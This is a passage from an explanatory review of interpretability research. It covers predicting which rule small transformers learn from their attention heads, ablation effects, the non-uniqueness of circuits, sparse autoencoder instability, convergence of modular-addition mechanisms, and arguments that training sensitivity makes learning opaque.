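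If a network fits its training set by following a rule, that rule still describes a real regularity in the training set, though perhaps not the only one. To find out whether a task requires a particular feature, researchers can remove the feature from the data and train again. When Shah and colleagues removed their linear feature, the networks learned the slab features they had previously ignored.

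### Reading the rule from attention

Even a claim about one network is useful only if it applies to inputs the researcher hasn't tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretations meet this standard on the parenthesis task, where the Nested and Equal-Count rules both fit the training data. They examined the networks' internals only on in-distribution inputs, where the two rules give the same answers, and tried to predict which rule each network would follow out of distribution.

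They trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, including none. They ran each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. Out of distribution, the one-layer networks never learned Nested, the two-layer ones tended to follow it, and the three-layer ones varied widely. Only three of the 270 rejected every out-of-distribution sequence, so "following Nested" usually means following it most of the time.

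Eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, instead accepted an unfamiliar sequence if it began with an opening parenthesis. This rule misclassifies half of the incorrect training sequences, so the networks can't have relied on it on sequences from the training distribution. Someone who worked out the networks' rule from familiar inputs alone would have wrongly predicted how they treat unfamiliar ones.

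An attention head assigns a weight to each position in the sequence, which sets how much information it takes from there. Li and colleagues recorded these weights at the end-of-sequence marker, where the network gives its answer, and made their prediction as follows:

1. Count the parentheses from left to right. A position is a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened up to that point. In), only the last position is a violation.
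2. A head tracks violations on a sequence if some threshold separates its weights, with every violation on one side and every other position on the other.
3. A head is "hierarchical" if it does this on at least 80% of the in-distribution sequences that contain both kinds of position.
4. Predict Nested if the network has at least one hierarchical head.

The idea is that a network needs information about violations to apply Nested, whereas it needs only the totals to apply Equal-Count. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed Nested, meaning they scored above 50% out of distribution. But only 68% of the networks that followed Nested had a hierarchical head. Finding such a head is therefore strong evidence that a network follows Nested, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

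The researchers also compared three ways of predicting which rule a network had learned, using networks set aside for testing. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen Nested network ranks above a randomly chosen non-Nested one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Random networks set aside | All networks of one depth and weight decay set aside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
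| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available for comparison, a network's training settings predict its rule better than its internals do. Looking at the internals helps when the settings are new. The one-layer networks inflate the middle column because they never learn Nested and never have hierarchical heads. The last column excludes them because it covers only settings that produced both outcomes, so its 0.73 is a better measure of how well the heads predict the rule.

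The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the sequence, are not based on violations, yet they predict the rule about as well as the hierarchical heads. Predicting the rule may therefore not require any insight into nesting. The researchers could explain in advance why the heads should indicate Nested, whereas using the statistics requires a set of networks whose rules are already known.

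Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 six-layer transformers trained to form questions, which differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule. Always guessing "hierarchical" would have been right nearly as often, since the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks followed that rule. The contrast is clearer with the networks that lacked the head, of which only about 40% followed the rule.

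Within each task, the study varied the seeds and, for parentheses, the training settings, but not the composition of the data. A link between a head and a rule that holds for one training set might not hold for a slightly different one. Wang and Murfet's two modified parenthesis datasets would be a good way to test this.

### When removing a mechanism strengthens the rule

If the hierarchical heads carry out Nested, disabling them should make a network follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Networks with "violation-detecting" heads, which always attend more to violations, then followed Nested less closely. "Sign-matching" heads attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. Disabling these heads made networks follow Nested more closely, so they seem to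 work against Nested even though they are a sign of it. Changing one head at a time gave the same results with smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

However, this result comes from sorting the heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution sequences. When the researchers sorted them by their behaviour on familiar sequences, as they had for the predictions, disabling either type tended to reduce out-of-distribution accuracy. The difference may arise partly because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar sequences favour violations on out-of-distribution ones. The conflict between what predicts the rule and what causes it is therefore weaker for the heads used for the predictions.

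In the question-formation networks, disabling the relevant heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so although these heads indicate the rule, the networks don't need them to follow it.

Disabling attention in the parenthesis networks reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects in and out of distribution were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If researchers disable parts of a network and test it only on familiar inputs to check whether a data change has altered its mechanism, they could therefore find no difference between two networks that follow different rules.

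### One network, many explanations

So far, we have assumed that each network has one mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each. Then they listed all its circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output, and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They also looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

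As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations a network allowed rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in the series had exactly one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy test for a candidate explanation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, which suggests that more demanding tasks narrow the choice, though perhaps not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

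Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences like *When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave the key to* with the right name. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 connections, and both scored 100%. The sets shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would.

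Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, but another of their measurements makes this less certain. When they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second set was still in place. The second set may depend on the few connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. Either way, a set of connections that can do the task in isolation isn't necessarily what the full network uses.

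*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small pilot study, provides similar evidence. It tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. Changing all 12 neurons flipped the model's preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone.

A claim about one network should therefore usually be "this mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour", not "this is the mechanism". Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting what the network will do. Two explanations of a parenthesis network that both predict it will reject ))(( are equally good for that purpose. If they disagree about ))((, running the network on that string will rule one out.

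### A changed model or an unstable tool

If searching the same network can yield different circuits, finding different circuits in two networks doesn't show that the networks differ, because the difference may come from the search.

This problem also affects sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a list of directions and describes each pattern of activity in the language model as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to interpret each direction, or "feature". Paulo and Belrose state their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Li and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the features depend heavily on the data.

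This can happen even while the first network stays fixed. Suppose its activity always lies along one of three perpendicular directions, each equally common, and the autoencoder has room for only two. With a small L1 penalty, the best list contains two of the directions and leaves out the third. There are three such lists, all equally good (the same kind of tie as in the Lasso example), so the autoencoder's starting weights can determine which one it learns. If one direction becomes 1% rarer in the text used to train the autoencoder, the best list leaves out that direction. A researcher might then report that a feature has disappeared from the first network, although that network hasn't changed.

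Three comparisons can separate the possible causes:

1. Apply the tool several times to one network, with a different seed for the tool each time. Any variation comes from the tool.
2. Apply it to several networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Any additional variation comes from training.
3. Apply it to networks trained on the changed data. A difference counts as an effect of the data only if it exceeds the variation in the first two comparisons.

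An out-of-distribution test provides an independent check because it doesn't use the interpretability tool. If ten autoencoders produce ten different lists of features while the network keeps rejecting ))((, the network's answers are no evidence that anything except the tool has changed.

### Do networks converge on the same mechanism?

Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks with different forms of attention learn different mechanisms for modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), after examining some of the same trained networks.

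For numbers at angles θ_a and θ_b on the circle, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write the results of the two mechanisms as

- Clock: (cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b))
- Pizza: (cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

The Clock result always lies on a circle of radius 1. The Pizza result has length 2·|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|, which is 2 when a and b coincide and shrinks to zero as they move to opposite sides of the circle, so its results fill a disc. In the supposed Clock network, the neurons' inputs formed a disc like those in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had considered characteristic of a Pizza. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in one of the Pizza networks look almost identical to their standard model of a neuron once the inputs are suitably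 reordered.

The agreement depends on the architecture and the level of description. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, needed four dimensions, and its activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as members of one family because the disc is a projection of the torus. A researcher interested in the exact geometry could equally count them as two solutions.

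This convergence is also of little use for understanding switches between rules. A network that has learned modular addition correctly gives the right answer for every possible pair of numbers, so two correct networks can't disagree on any input. Their agreement doesn't imply that networks will agree on a task whose training data fit two different rules.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads four times, with different starting weights and data orders. They calculated every head's susceptibility for each of many tokens, then drew a map for each model that placed tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The four models used different heads to continue repeated text, but similar kinds of token, such as word endings and numbers, appeared in similar parts of all four maps.

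The claim that a particular head continues repeated text is about one model, but the claim that models trained this way develop such heads may hold much more widely. However, the comparison of the maps is mainly visual, and the mapping method can distort large distances. In the main model, a single dimension also accounted for about 95% of the variation in susceptibilities, which could make the maps look alike even if finer details differed.

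Two networks can converge on the same algorithm at one level of description even though each has multiple possible explanations, because each can contain many circuits that could do the task alone.

### Does sensitivity make learning opaque?

Stein and Raidl draw a more general conclusion from the sensitivity of training. They argue that it helps to make learning itself opaque, even to people with full access to the code and data. Their argument has six steps:

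1. Learning is opaque to the extent that researchers don't understand how the weights develop during training. This includes broad features, such as how fast training converges.
2. Training is a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time according to a rule. The weights are the state, the learning algorithm is the rule and the training data are the environment.
3. Three properties make complex natural systems hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting state, feedback between the parts and the whole, and sensitivity to the environment.
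4. Training has all three properties.
5. Sensitivity to the starting weights and to the data prevents researchers from foreseeing even the broad course of training. Feedback makes a usable theory of the weights hard to find, so researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics, which bring their own problems.
6. These properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would change learning itself. Some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible.

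The evidence for the fourth step is uneven. Feedback is clear, since each weight's update depends on a gradient that depends on all the other weights. For data sensitivity, changing how images are paired with labels, or the order of the training examples, affects training speed and accuracy, but many of these changes to the data are large. For the starting weights, Stein and Raidl cite experiments that changed the distribution from which the weights were drawn. In one case the test error differed by up to 12%, and in another only one of the two networks converged. Kwok and colleagues provide better evidence of sensitivity to the starting state itself, because changing a single starting weight in their experiments was enough to separate two runs.

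The fifth step is the most doubtful, because a sensitive system can be easy to understand. One of Stein and Raidl's own examples is a ball on the ridge of a roof. A tiny push decides which side it rolls down, but anyone can see the two outcomes and what decides between them. Another example is the equation x_new = 4x(1 − x), where starting at 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten steps and starting at 0.52 gives 0.996. This rule is also completely known, but unlike the ball, it has no small set of outcomes and no simple way to see which starting values lead where.

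Some switches can be predicted without training the network. In the three-layer two-feature example, the network learns the feature with the larger product of strength and starting weight. Some effects of the starting distribution are just as easy to predict. In a 30-layer ReLU network without biases, halving the variance of all the starting weights makes the output 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times smaller, so the network might fail to train.

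Stein and Raidl also cite Koh and Liang's altered dog photograph, which flipped 16 predictions. They argue that nobody could anticipate this effect by looking at the image, because the alteration is invisible. But Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating what it would do, so the case shows that looking at training data is a poor way to predict its effect, not that the effect is unpredictable. Stein and Raidl could reply that they mean practical understanding, which requires foreseeing the broad consequences without an exact calculation. The photograph does support their view under that definition, but the two-feature rule is still evidence against it.

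Prediction has also worked in larger networks, at least for groups of runs. Marty and colleagues predicted the dataset sizes at which networks switch from colour to shape. Varma and colleagues' theory correctly implied ungrokking, in which a network returns to memorising when trained on a smaller dataset. Predicting the outcome of a single run is harder. The experiments with mixed grammar data, for example, don't provide a way to tell from the starting weights which rule a run will learn. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied reveal the rule only after training.

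Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to the data also makes explanations of training less general, so that an explanation might work for one training distribution and fail for another. They know of no study that tests whether explanations of training dynamics hold across distributions or orders of the data. Research on grokking comes fairly close, since Varma and colleagues tested predictions of their efficiency explanation at many dataset sizes and on several tasks. A fuller test would fix the explanation in advance, vary the training distribution in small steps and record where the explanation's predictions begin to fail.
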